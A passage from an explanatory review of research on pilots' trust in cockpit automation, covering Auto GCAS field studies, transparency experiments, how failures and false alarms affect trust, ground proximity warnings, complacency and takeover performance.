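Some of what pilots heard about Auto GCAS was wrong. One rumour was that it didn't work, but the crashed aircraft behind the rumour had never had it installed. A false story like this can lower a pilot's trust before the pilot has used the system. Other pilots thought they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had used a different system, perhaps because several systems had similar names.

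The test pilots described their attitude as healthy scepticism, meaning that they withheld trust until they had evidence that the system worked. To see how their trust had changed, the researchers gave them a graph with capability on one axis, trust on the other, and a diagonal line where the two matched. Eleven pilots marked their first and current positions. They tended to start below the line and move towards it, ending slightly below. On average, engineers followed a similar path.

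These graphs are weak evidence of how trust developed, because each person marked both points at the same time, the first from memory. People who have come to trust a system may exaggerate their early doubts. The graphs also don't show calibration as Lee and See define it, because the pilots judged the system's capability themselves. Read literally, a point just below the line means that the pilot trusts the system a little less than he or she thinks it deserves. That may reflect a wish to stay careful more than doubt about Auto GCAS.

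*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports from interviews that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also knew from testing that it was reliable, and its recovery manoeuvre matched their training. The head-up display helped them anticipate the manoeuvre by showing two chevrons (arrowheads) that move in from the sides as a collision gets closer and meet when the recovery begins.

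When asked to place the pilots on the graph, one engineer marked one point for their trust that Auto GCAS would save the aircraft and another for their trust that it would not interfere. Pilots learn about the two in different ways. A pilot can fly low through a valley and see that the system stays out of the way, but that flight doesn't prove that it would act in an emergency.

Most of the test pilots were comfortable with a system that does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. The commercial pilots were much more cautious about AI agents, but the test pilots were judging Auto GCAS, a single function that they knew well. They had also helped to develop it, and Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have biased them in its favour. Several thought that it would help other pilots but that they were too good to need it themselves.

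### Three years with operational pilots

After Auto GCAS entered service in September 2014, Air Force researchers planned a four-year field study of pilots who had not helped develop it. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) lists bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea among the planned sites. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021), a presentation from the Air Force Research Laboratory, summarises three yearly rounds of surveys and interviews.

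| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust, in Lyons's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Highly variable, "moderate at best" |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto GCAS, and some were confused about it. Some units flew with it switched off or turned it off for formation flights. In the survey of 142 pilots, trust was independently related to how well pilots thought the system performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and how close to perfect they believed automation is in general. The last is part of what Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust. The survey collected all its answers at one time, so it can't show whether pilots trust Auto GCAS because they see benefits in it or see more benefits because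 they already trust it.

In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed the first year's interviews. They asked pilots how their opinions had developed, what they understood of the system, and what stories they had heard, then looked for themes in the answers. Like the test pilots, the operational pilots described a healthy scepticism. Reliable performance increased their trust, especially when the system had saved lives.

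Ho and colleagues also found that pilots blamed faults on hardware problems. This helps explain how trust could grow while the system was still making many errors. A pilot who blames a faulty part can still believe the collision-prediction method is sound and expect a repair to fix the problem. Lyons likewise says that technical information and knowing what to blame were the key to handling early errors. But an explanation helps pilots calibrate their trust only if it is true. If an error came from the terrain map or the software, blaming the hardware would leave a pilot with too much trust.

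Ho and colleagues conclude that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately in the first year, while Lyons calls trust moderate at best. Moderate trust may well have been appropriate for a new system with frequent errors, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict. But neither account compares what individual pilots expected with how often the system worked, so "appropriately" is a judgement from interviews rather than a measurement.

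### The saves and the video

The first confirmed save became public in February 2015, when the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with keeping an F-16 from hitting the ground in Syria. The researchers sent out their first large survey two months later, so even the pilots who answered in the first year could have heard about a save. Lyons reports that this early success strongly increased trust.

A later save, on 5 May 2016, had more influence. A foreign student pilot was practising combat manoeuvres over the southwestern United States with an instructor in another F-16. The student lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft headed for the ground. According to Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Auto GCAS had already begun its recovery when the student woke to the instructor repeating "recover" and started to pull up too.

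The Air Force declassified the cockpit video, and AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* describes how clearly the footage shows what would almost certainly have happened without the system. Lyons calls this save the tipping point in the second year, and by the third year the video had become "kind of legendary". Pilots who had never experienced an automatic recovery could watch the system save someone in the same type of aircraft.

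By August 2016, the Air Force credited Auto GCAS with saving four pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 saves involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and Hobbs and Li also reported 13 pilots saved in 2023. The total may be higher now, because Lockheed Martin's account describes an installation due in 2020 as a future plan.

Other things changed during the study. Training began to include the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a pilot start a similar recovery on purpose. Instructors taught Auto GCAS as part of the normal curriculum, and more pilots experienced activations. Pilots also became concerned about a new kind of nuisance in the second year, but a fix was on the way by the third. Lyons attributes much of the rise in trust to the saves and the video, and the interviews support this. But because so much changed at once, the study can't separate their effect from that of training and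 experience.

The study shows changes in the group more clearly than changes in individual pilots, because Lyons gives totals for each year without matching each pilot's answers across years. Some of the rise in trust could therefore come from new pilots who had learned to fly the F-16 with Auto GCAS installed. The number of survey answers also fell by almost half. If pilots who disliked the system were more likely to stop answering, average trust would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. That seems unlikely to explain the whole change from highly variable to universal trust, since the interviews showed the same trend, but it could have exaggerated the rise.

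### Whether explanation improves trust or calibration

Auto GCAS pilots learned from briefings, chevrons and stories, so we can't isolate the effect of explanation on trust from their experience. NASA tested that effect in a simulator with a program that recommends where to land when an aircraft can't reach its destination. For *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators. In each of six scenarios, they had to divert six aircraft under time pressure.

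The program always recommended an airport and runway, and each pilot used three versions of its display. One gave no explanation, another added the probability that the aircraft would land at the first attempt, and the fullest also gave reasons, such as the weather along the route. Pilots could look up the underlying data in every version. The best airport offered an 80% to 100% chance of landing at the first attempt for half the aircraft, and only 40% to 65% for the other half.

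Pilots rated their trust lowest when the program's recommendations came without an explanation and highest when they came with reasons. Explanations also made pilots check less. They looked at the airport's weather or approach charts for 62% to 65% of recommendations without an explanation, compared with 28% to 44% in the other two versions.

The probability seems to have affected pilots' behaviour more than the reasons did. When the program showed a good chance of landing, pilots looked for another airport 38% of the time, compared with 74% when it gave no probability. With reasons added, the figure was almost the same, at 37%. When the chance was poor, pilots looked for another airport about three-quarters of the time in every version.

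Sadler and colleagues found that explanation had no statistically significant effect on whether pilots followed the advice, although they state in their summary that agreement increased with explanation. Agreement was already between 73% and 95%, so it had little room to rise, and 12 pilots were too few to reveal a small change.

The experiment shows that explanation can raise trust, but not whether it improves calibration. The program always recommended the option that was best by its own calculations, so pilots lost nothing by checking less, and the researchers could not see whether an explanation would have helped them catch a mistake. A test of calibration would need to include some bad recommendations and count how often pilots rejected those and accepted the good ones. An explanation that raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations equally would increase trust without improving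 judgement.

Pilots' trust may have been poorly calibrated for risky landings. They followed the advice less often when the chance of landing was poor, although the program had found the best available airport in those cases too. They may have mistaken a bad situation for bad advice, or they may have trusted the program just as much but wanted more certainty before sending an aircraft into a risky landing, as the trust threshold would predict. The trust ratings can't show which explanation is right, because the experimenters took them after each version of the display and not after each type of landing. The reasons had not made the program's method clear to everyone, since one pilot later suggested a way of choosing airports that was effectively the one it already used.

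The chevrons in the F-16 may do more to calibrate pilots' trust. A pilot approaching the ground can compare the chevrons' movement with their own sense of when to pull up, and so check the system's prediction without waiting for an activation. Lyons reports that pilots liked the chevrons and found that they made the system more predictable. The test pilots had disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default, partly because some feared that pilots would use them to fly closer to the ground. No experiment has yet compared pilots' trust in Auto GCAS with and without the chevrons.

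### Strong trust in a function the pilot has never seen act

In the third year of the field study, about two-thirds of the surveyed pilots had never experienced an activation, yet Lyons describes trust as very high and universal.

Pilots can reasonably base their trust largely on other people's experience. Suppose 600 F-16s flew with Auto GCAS for five years and it saved 12 of them. That is one save per 250 aircraft-years, so almost no pilot could learn from personal experience how well the system works. Reports from the whole fleet give a pilot far more evidence than their own flights do.

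Reports of saves show that the system can work, but not how often it fails. To estimate the failure rate, a pilot would also need to know about every crash that Auto GCAS should have prevented but didn't. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and the test pilots saw data on how close the system came to that target. A pilot who has only watched the video would have much the same impression if the true figure were 80%.

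A single story can also affect many pilots' trust at once. If a hundred pilots trust Auto GCAS because of the same video, their agreement is hardly stronger evidence that the system works than the video alone. A false rumour could likewise lower trust across a squadron.

A button that starts the recovery lets pilots feel Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up for themselves. They still have to take on trust that the system would detect the ground in time if they were unconscious.

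US Navy pilots will be the next to face this problem. The Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and Growler electronic-warfare aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The system's record in the F-16 is only partial evidence of how it will perform in these aircraft, which handle differently and need their own predictions of how a recovery will go. That record may still lead Navy pilots to trust the system strongly from the first day, before it has saved anyone in the aircraft they fly.

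## How failures and false alarms lower trust

A Navy pilot who trusts Auto GCAS because of its record in the F-16 may later see it pull up for no apparent reason, or hear that it failed to act. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot thought a single mistake would probably make pilots switch such a system off. In experiments, how much the same error lowers trust depends on how the task ended, whether the person could have managed alone, and how well the automation had worked until then.

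### The outcome and the person's own ability

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, studied these influences with a picture-memory task unrelated to flying. Seventy-five people, with an average age of 23, looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. They then wrote about famous people for four minutes, which made the pictures harder to remember.

In each of 40 trials, participants saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An automated aid recommended one of the two, and they made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was right, they rated their trust in the aid on a slider. Yang and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

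| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as right advice raised it. Yang and colleagues compared trials that differed only in whether the advice was right and found a medium-sized effect on trust (d = .62 and .66).

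Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by how good it was. Among people whose first choice was right, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if their final answer was wrong and by 3.7 points if it was right (d = .36). A pilot might likewise forgive the same swerve more easily if it ended safely than if it damaged the aircraft.

The experiment can't show that the outcome alone made the difference. There were only two pictures to choose from, so a person who first chose the right one could end up wrong only by following the bad advice. People probably followed the aid on trials where they trusted it more, so their trust had further to fall. They may also have resented having given up a correct answer because of the aid. A better test would leave the outcome to chance, as when two pilots accept the same late flare and only one meets a gust.

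Trust in the aid showed a contrast effect, meaning that people judged the aid by comparing its performance with their own. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when their first choice had been wrong and by 1.2 when it had been right (d = .53). Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when their first choice had been right, but this result is less certain (d = .24, p = .07).

The apparent difficulty of the task matters for a similar reason. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) describe work by Madhavan and Wiegmann suggesting that trust suffers when automation makes mistakes about targets that the operator finds easy to identify. By the same reasoning, a pilot would lose more trust in software if it drifted off the centreline on a calm day than if it did so in a strong crosswind. That can be sensible, because an error in easy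 conditions suggests a basic fault. But a task that is easy for a person, such as recognising a runway through glare, may be hard for a machine.

Yang and colleagues consider it irrational for outcomes and people's own ability to affect trust in this way. This is irrational if trust is only a judgement of reliability, because each wrong recommendation was equally good evidence of how often the aid failed. But trust is also a judgement of whether the aid helps, and an aid helps more when it corrects a mistake than when it agrees with a right answer.

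These effects were small compared with that of repeated failures. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in the group with the 70% reliable aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid. Reliability did not significantly affect how much trust changed after any one recommendation, so the least reliable aid probably ended lowest because it failed most often. Outcomes may matter more in an aircraft, where they range from a slight wobble to a crash.

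### One failure after many successes

The aid in the picture task failed between 4 and 12 times in 40 trials. In a 2012 experiment, Manzey and others studied much rarer failures. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. In one group, the aid was right 20 times in a row and then wrong. In another, it was wrong about the first fault, right about the next 20 and then wrong again.

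Manzey and others explained the results with two feedback loops. In the positive loop, correct diagnoses raise trust, so people put less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, they have even less reason to check next time. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and prompts more checking, and one failure has a much stronger effect than one success.

In the group with 20 successes, trust rose at first, but the failure lowered it to slightly below its starting level. In the group with the early failure, trust dropped at once, and Manzey and others estimated that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for it. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

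In the picture task, by contrast, about three correct recommendations offset a wrong one. The two experiments used different tasks and rating scales, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that a failure would lower trust more when an aid has seemed perfect than when people already expect failures.

With the weights and starting values used earlier for the hypothetical pilot, Guo and Yang's model predicts that 20 successes and one failure would leave trust at 0.83, up from 0.67 at the start. The students' trust instead fell below its starting level, so 20 successes protected it much less than those weights imply. The smaller second drop fits Guo and Yang's model better than it fits Raeth and Reising's simulation, in which trust sank lower with repeated failures. But the students rated their trust only before each half-hour block and at the end, so the ratings may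 have missed the lowest point after the early failure.

The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Students who had experienced it kept checking 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% in the other group. Losing some trust also made students better at catching the aid's mistakes. Across the whole experiment, which included two groups with shorter sessions, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail earlier accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

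### Misses, false alarms and correct actions that look wrong

A warning system can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, argue that these errors affect pilots differently. A pilot who fears a miss keeps looking for the danger even while the system is silent. A false alarm usually does little harm by itself, but it makes the pilot doubt the next warning and take time to check it.

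Most warnings can be false even when the system detects nearly every danger. Let p be the share of approaches that are dangerous, h the share of dangerous approaches that trigger a warning, and f the share of safe approaches that trigger one. The chance that a warning is genuine is:

p h / [p h + (1 − p) f]

Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 is dangerous and the system detects 99% of these. If it also gives a warning on 1 safe approach in 10, only about 1 warning in 10,000 is genuine. Cutting the false alarms to 1 safe approach in 50,000 raises this to about 1 in 3. The system detects danger equally well in both cases, but pilots have far more reason to believe its warnings in the second.

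It is less clear how closely operators' trust follows the false-alarm rate. Wilson and colleagues gave 22 drone operators a target detector with either 10% or 30% false alarms and found no clear difference in trust between the groups. The difference seemed larger among the most tired operators, but this result comes from very few people. The operators had to verify every alert, which may have made false ones seem routine.

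Pilots may also think a system has made an error when it is working as designed. Designers make collision warnings cautious because sensors are imperfect and other aircraft are unpredictable, so some commands will seem unnecessary. Pritchett and Hansman cite a survey about the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots commands to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of these commands, sometimes because they could see the other aircraft or had heard its crew's intentions on the radio. A pilot who has information the system lacks can reject a command without losing trust in the system.

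In a simulation, Pritchett and Hansman asked 12 people to judge when an aircraft on a parallel approach was turning towards them. When the display showed the rule that an alerting system would use, people reacted closer to the time when the system would have alerted them. The participants included three flight instructors but no airline pilots, and the experiment measured agreement, not trust. It still suggests that pilots might accept an odd but safe manoeuvre more readily if they could see the reason for it. The Ribbit crew lost trust when the nose dropped suddenly after takeoff, even when the motion was safe.

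### How ground proximity warnings lost credibility

Airlines began fitting ground proximity warning systems in the 1970s to stop crews from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Early versions sounded so often in safe conditions that pilots learned to doubt them. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-81-19 and -20*, a 1981 letter to the aviation regulator, that unwanted warnings had reached a rate of one in every ten approaches.

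The letter describes a Boeing paper on what the company called "The Delayed Response Syndrome". Pilots normally respond to a critical warning in 1 to 4 seconds, but flight and voice recordings showed that they took 5 to 15 seconds, or longer, to respond to "pull up". Boeing thought they had got used to checking their instruments first. But most of the warnings came while air traffic controllers were guiding the aircraft by radar, so some pilots may have hesitated because they trusted the controller.

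The NTSB supported its concern with two Boeing 727 crashes, neither of which clearly shows distrust. Near Pensacola, Florida, in 1978, the aircraft kept descending during nine seconds of warnings, which ended when the flight engineer switched the system off because he mistakenly believed he had been ordered to. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation A-92-39 through -44* (1992) adds that the pilots thought the warning meant they were descending too fast, and the captain reduced the rate of descent. On Tenerife in 1980, the pilot applied full power and reversed the aircraft's turn but did not climb. Both crews may have believed the warning but misunderstood what it required.

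The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Human factors in accidents due to controlled flight into the ground* (1985) separates false warnings, which come from technical faults, from nuisance warnings, which sound as designed in a situation the crew knows is safe. Both can teach pilots to dismiss genuine warnings. But in some of the accidents it describes, the crew responded only partly. One crew, with 13 seconds of warning, stopped descending but flew level until a wing struck the top of a mountain. The Civil Aviation Authority concluded that the crew would have avoided the crash by climbing at the first warning.

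Later designs addressed several of these problems. Early equipment gave the same "pull up" warning for four different kinds of danger, while newer versions could announce the cause, such as "terrain" or "sink rate". The NTSB also wanted systems to take airspeed into account, which would give crews more time. In the Azores in 1989, a Boeing 707 hit a ridge six and a half seconds after its warning began, killing all 144 people on board. The NTSB calculated that a newer system could have warned the crew up to 28 seconds before impact.

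The enhanced system that followed compares the aircraft's position with a digital terrain map to warn of steep ground ahead, but it still depends on accurate data. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) presents Honeywell's records of more than 18 million flights. In those records, 44% of the alerts from the terrain-map functions occurred because the destination runway was missing from the database. Often the operator had not installed the latest update. Only about 2% of the alerts came from a premature descent or flight towards terrain or an obstacle.

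Unwanted warnings have therefore become much rarer, but they still outnumber genuine ones. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a UK study that estimated about 26 of the most urgent terrain warnings per million flights between April 2005 and March 2006, thousands of times fewer than one in every ten approaches. The Civil Aviation Authority found that false and nuisance warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones, although the flight recordings alone contain 42 unwanted warnings and 12 genuine ones. Crews reacted in time to all 12 genuine warnings.

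Twelve timely responses are too few to show that the delays have ended, and IATA's response times leave out alerts that pilots did not respond to at all. The head of the working group on these accidents at the NBAA, the US business aviation association, says that response rates are "generally quite poor". Fewer false alarms may have helped airline crews without solving the problem everywhere.

### Whether distrust spreads between aircraft

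A pilot who commands several uncrewed aircraft may lose trust in all of them when one fails, which psychologists call the pull-down effect. Laboratory experiments had found this effect in students, so Joseph Lyons and four colleagues tested for it in 13 experienced US fighter pilots. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes their experiment.

Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator while commanding four uncrewed aircraft. In four scenarios, one aircraft made errors, and in the other two, all four worked perfectly. Pilots had to watch for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one aircraft to strike a target on the ground. Each pilot therefore encountered 12 reliable aircraft in groups with a faulty one and 8 in groups with no faults.

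A faulty aircraft in the group increased pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the reliable ones. Lyons and his colleagues also gave some of the aircraft different names and suggested they had different capabilities, to see whether this would help pilots judge them separately, but it made no clear difference.

The sample is too small to rule out a pull-down effect. A simple comparison of two conditions with 13 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. It would usually miss an effect the size of the outcome bias in the picture task. Observing each pilot repeatedly may have made the experiment more sensitive than this, but it doesn't make 13 people representative of all pilots. Lyons called for replication in other groups and settings.

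The pilots may have judged each aircraft separately because of their experience, as Lyons and his colleagues suggest, or because the task of finding the faulty aircraft made them pay attention to the differences between the aircraft. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to give students and pilots the same task.

When one aircraft fails, it is sometimes reasonable for a pilot to trust the others less. If an aircraft veers off course because its sensor is dirty, the pilot has little reason to doubt the rest. But a software error could affect every aircraft with the same software, as with the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. A pilot who doesn't know the cause should probably trust the whole group somewhat less until engineers find it.

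### Telling a justified drop from an excessive one

A drop in trust is justified if it brings the pilot's expectations closer to the system's actual failure rate, and excessive if the pilot then expects many more failures than actually occur. We can't tell which it is from the size of the drop alone, because the size also depends on what the pilot expected before.

Suppose a fleet has made 10,000 automatic landings with two failures, and a pilot then sees a third. The observed rate rises from 2 to about 3 failures per 10,000 landings. A pilot who knew the record should lose very little trust, while one who believed the system never failed should lose more and will then judge its reliability more accurately. Either pilot would be overreacting if they now expected a failure in every 20 landings. The true rate is uncertain after only three failures, but it plausibly lies between about 0.6 and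 9 per 10,000, far below one in 20.

The conditions in which failures happen also matter. If all three failures happened in the 100 landings on wet runways, the failure rate there is 3%. That would justify a large drop in trust for landings on wet runways but not on dry ones. Pilots can't see this difference from the overall rate, so a useful failure report has to describe the conditions as well as the result.

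A pilot may learn from an injury that failures are more dangerous than they had thought, which is a good reason to raise the trust threshold. But the severity of a failure is not evidence of how often the system fails.

Pilots need to know how often a warning system misses real dangers and how often it gives false alarms. Pilots who doubted a warning from an early ground proximity system were usually right, but ignoring one could be disastrous. In a NASA study, Porter and Loomis (1981) found that ground proximity and minimum-altitude warnings had prompted the recovery in about 18 serious incidents and were apparently the only warning in six of them.

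Even if only 1 warning in 10,000 is genuine, climbing at once is the better choice when a crash would be more than 10,000 times as bad as an unnecessary climb. In cloud or darkness, a pilot cannot quickly tell whether a warning is genuine. The NTSB therefore recommended in 1981 that crews climb immediately unless they could instantly see that they were clear of the ground.

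## When trust exceeds what the system can do

A pilot whose automation has worked on every flight has no evidence against it, unlike the pilots who doubted the early ground proximity warnings after hearing false alarms. In the positive loop that Manzey and others described, the pilot then trusts the automation more and checks it less, and may come to expect more of it than it can do. The pilot also flies less by hand, and so loses practice and has a vaguer idea of what the aircraft is doing. If the automation then fails or is used in a situation it was not built for, the pilot notices late and is poorly prepared to take over.

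*Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026), which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, cites the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as a sign that aviation has not solved this problem. The crew trusted the automatic throttle to hold the Boeing 777's speed during the approach. The throttle had not broken down, but it was in a mode that did not control speed. The aircraft slowed well below its target speed, and the crew reacted too late to keep it from striking the seawall short of the runway.

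### How checking declines

Human-factors researchers use "complacency" to mean poor monitoring of automation that seems to be working. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, studied it by giving 24 adults three cockpit-like tasks on a computer. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand, while automation monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, and participants had to catch the faults the automation missed. The researchers told them to focus on the two manual tasks but also to supervise the automation.

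One group had constant automation, which missed 2 faults in every ten-minute block for some people and 7 for others. The other group had variable automation, which alternated between missing 2 and missing 7. The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes, but after that the variable group caught significantly more of the faults the automation missed. They were catching over 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment to imitate a complete failure. The constant group then improved, but still did worse than the variable group.

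Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people. Again, those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer faults after about 20 minutes. The 1992 participants may be among the 40, so the two reports may not be independent evidence. The 1993 paper also reports that people caught faults very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only job, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. People using reliable automation could therefore still monitor it, but they did so poorly when other jobs competed for their attention.

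The missed faults don't prove that people overtrusted the automation, because a person can distrust a gauge and still be too busy to look at it. But the study's design would have made overtrust hard to correct. A fault that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds, so a participant who was looking elsewhere had no sign of having missed it and would have thought the automation more reliable than it was.

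### When checking less is reasonable

Checking takes attention away from other work, so it can be rational to check a reliable system less. Let p be the chance that a check catches a fault the pilot would otherwise miss, L the harm this prevents, and c the cost of looking away from something else. The check is worth making if:

p × L > c

Suppose the effort of a check, c, is 1 and the loss avoided by catching a fault, L, is 1,000. If 1 check in 100 catches a fault, the average benefit of a check is 10, and the pilot should keep checking. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the average benefit is 0.1, and the pilot's attention is better spent elsewhere. But if the fault would destroy the aircraft and L is 1,000,000, the average benefit is 100 even at that lower rate, and checking is worthwhile again. A pilot who checks less is therefore making a mistake only if the reduction is larger than the failure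 rate and the consequences of a fault justify.

By this standard, the participants in the gauge experiment may have had good reason to neglect the gauges. They had been told to concentrate on other jobs, and a missed fault soon went away. But this doesn't explain the difference between the groups, since the instructions and the consequences of neglecting the gauges were the same for both. People whose automation missed 7 faults per block also didn't do significantly better than those whose automation missed 2, although their checks were more likely to find something. With 24 people split between four versions of the task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a change in reliability seems to have kept people more alert than a high failure rate did.

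Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this, drawing on a theory that people form a fixed opinion of a device early on and stop questioning it if it always behaves the same way. Most flight equipment behaves much the same from one month to the next, so it is more like the constant automation.

Evidence from cars is less consistent. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the car was partly driving itself. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

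### More automation and harder takeovers

Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers more of these stages or does more of the work within one. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and others on the effects of raising the degree. People generally did better and had less work while the automation worked, but they were less aware of the situation and did worse when they had to take over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall.

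The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments. Few included the size of their effects, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | .51 |
| Performance after it stopped | 9 | −.34 |
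| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −.24 |

The pattern was stronger in experiments that compared automation that helped analyse a situation with automation that also chose the action. Tau was .68 for routine work and −.90 after a failure. This would support keeping pilots involved in decisions even when software could make them. But the −.90 comes from only two experiments, both by members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. Tau also measures only how consistently performance falls, so a value near −1 could describe a small loss.

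Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces. In a reply to Kaber, who ran several of the pooled experiments, they argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. Most of the 18 experiments used students, and the typical one gave a single person a simplified task. A pilot who takes over an aircraft, by contrast, has a colleague, checklists and perhaps other automation that still works.

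Griffiths and colleagues' own experiment supports part of the lumberjack effect. They asked 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart for three half-hour periods. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the student decided whether the aircraft would come too close. For the other half, the automation found the conflicts and moved one aircraft to a new altitude. Both versions dealt with 24 conflicts and missed 6. Students whose automation did the whole job took an average of 12.1 seconds longer than the others to resolve a conflict it had missed. They did not miss significantly more conflicts overall, and their workload was lower, but not by a statistically significant amount.

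These students also trusted their automation more, but that may not explain the delay. When Griffiths and colleagues compared each student's ratings over time, students were more likely to catch a missed conflict when their trust was above their own average. An earlier experiment by the same group had found that rising trust slowed people down, but this one did not. Trust may have risen when students understood the automation well enough to predict its mistakes. If so, lowering a pilot's trust would not necessarily make the pilot take over faster, and keeping the pilot involved in the task could be more useful.

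A pilot can lose track of a situation within minutes, but skill probably takes longer to fade. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people let automation do one of their tasks for ten minutes and then did it by hand again, repeating this four times. They did not perform significantly worse after the automated periods. *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation* (2026) warns that skills can fade over the longer term and says pilots need training or selected tasks to maintain them. It is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how quickly those skills fade.

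The interviews with trainee pilots suggest how overtrust and lack of practice could combine. In *Investigating Young Pilots’ Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, Bender and Hayden (2025) report that instructors had to correct a belief among students that automation lets them "sit back and relax". Six of the seven trainees said that they disconnect the automation and fly by hand if they have difficulty with it. That plan is sound if the pilot notices the difficulty and is in practice, but long reliance on automation may make pilots less likely to notice and leave them out of practice.

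### Why experience may never correct overtrust

The better version of the automated gauges missed 2 faults every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. The air traffic automation missed 4 an hour. American and European guidance for certifying large airliners sets limits many orders of magnitude lower. A "major" failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's work, should happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could cause serious injuries, and once in a billion hours for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the aircraft.

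If failures happen at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is:

e^(−λt)

The table applies this to a pilot who uses one function for 20,000 hours, a long airline career. It assumes that each certified function fails as often as its limit allows.

| Function | Failures per hour | Expected failures in a career | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gauges, better version | 12 | 240,000 | Practically zero |
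| Air traffic automation | 4 | 80,000 | Practically zero |
| Certified, major failure | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% |
| Certified, hazardous failure | 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| Certified, catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion | 0.00002 | 99.998% |

A laboratory participant who expects perfect automation may see it fail within minutes, but most pilots would finish their careers without seeing even a major failure of the function. Pilots can also learn little about how safe the function is from their own good experience with it. If a function fails on average once in 10,000 hours, ten times the limit for major failures, a pilot still has a 90% chance of using it for 1,000 hours without a failure. The chance is 99% for a function that just meets the limit. In Guo and Yang's model, trust would be near its long-run maximum in both cases.

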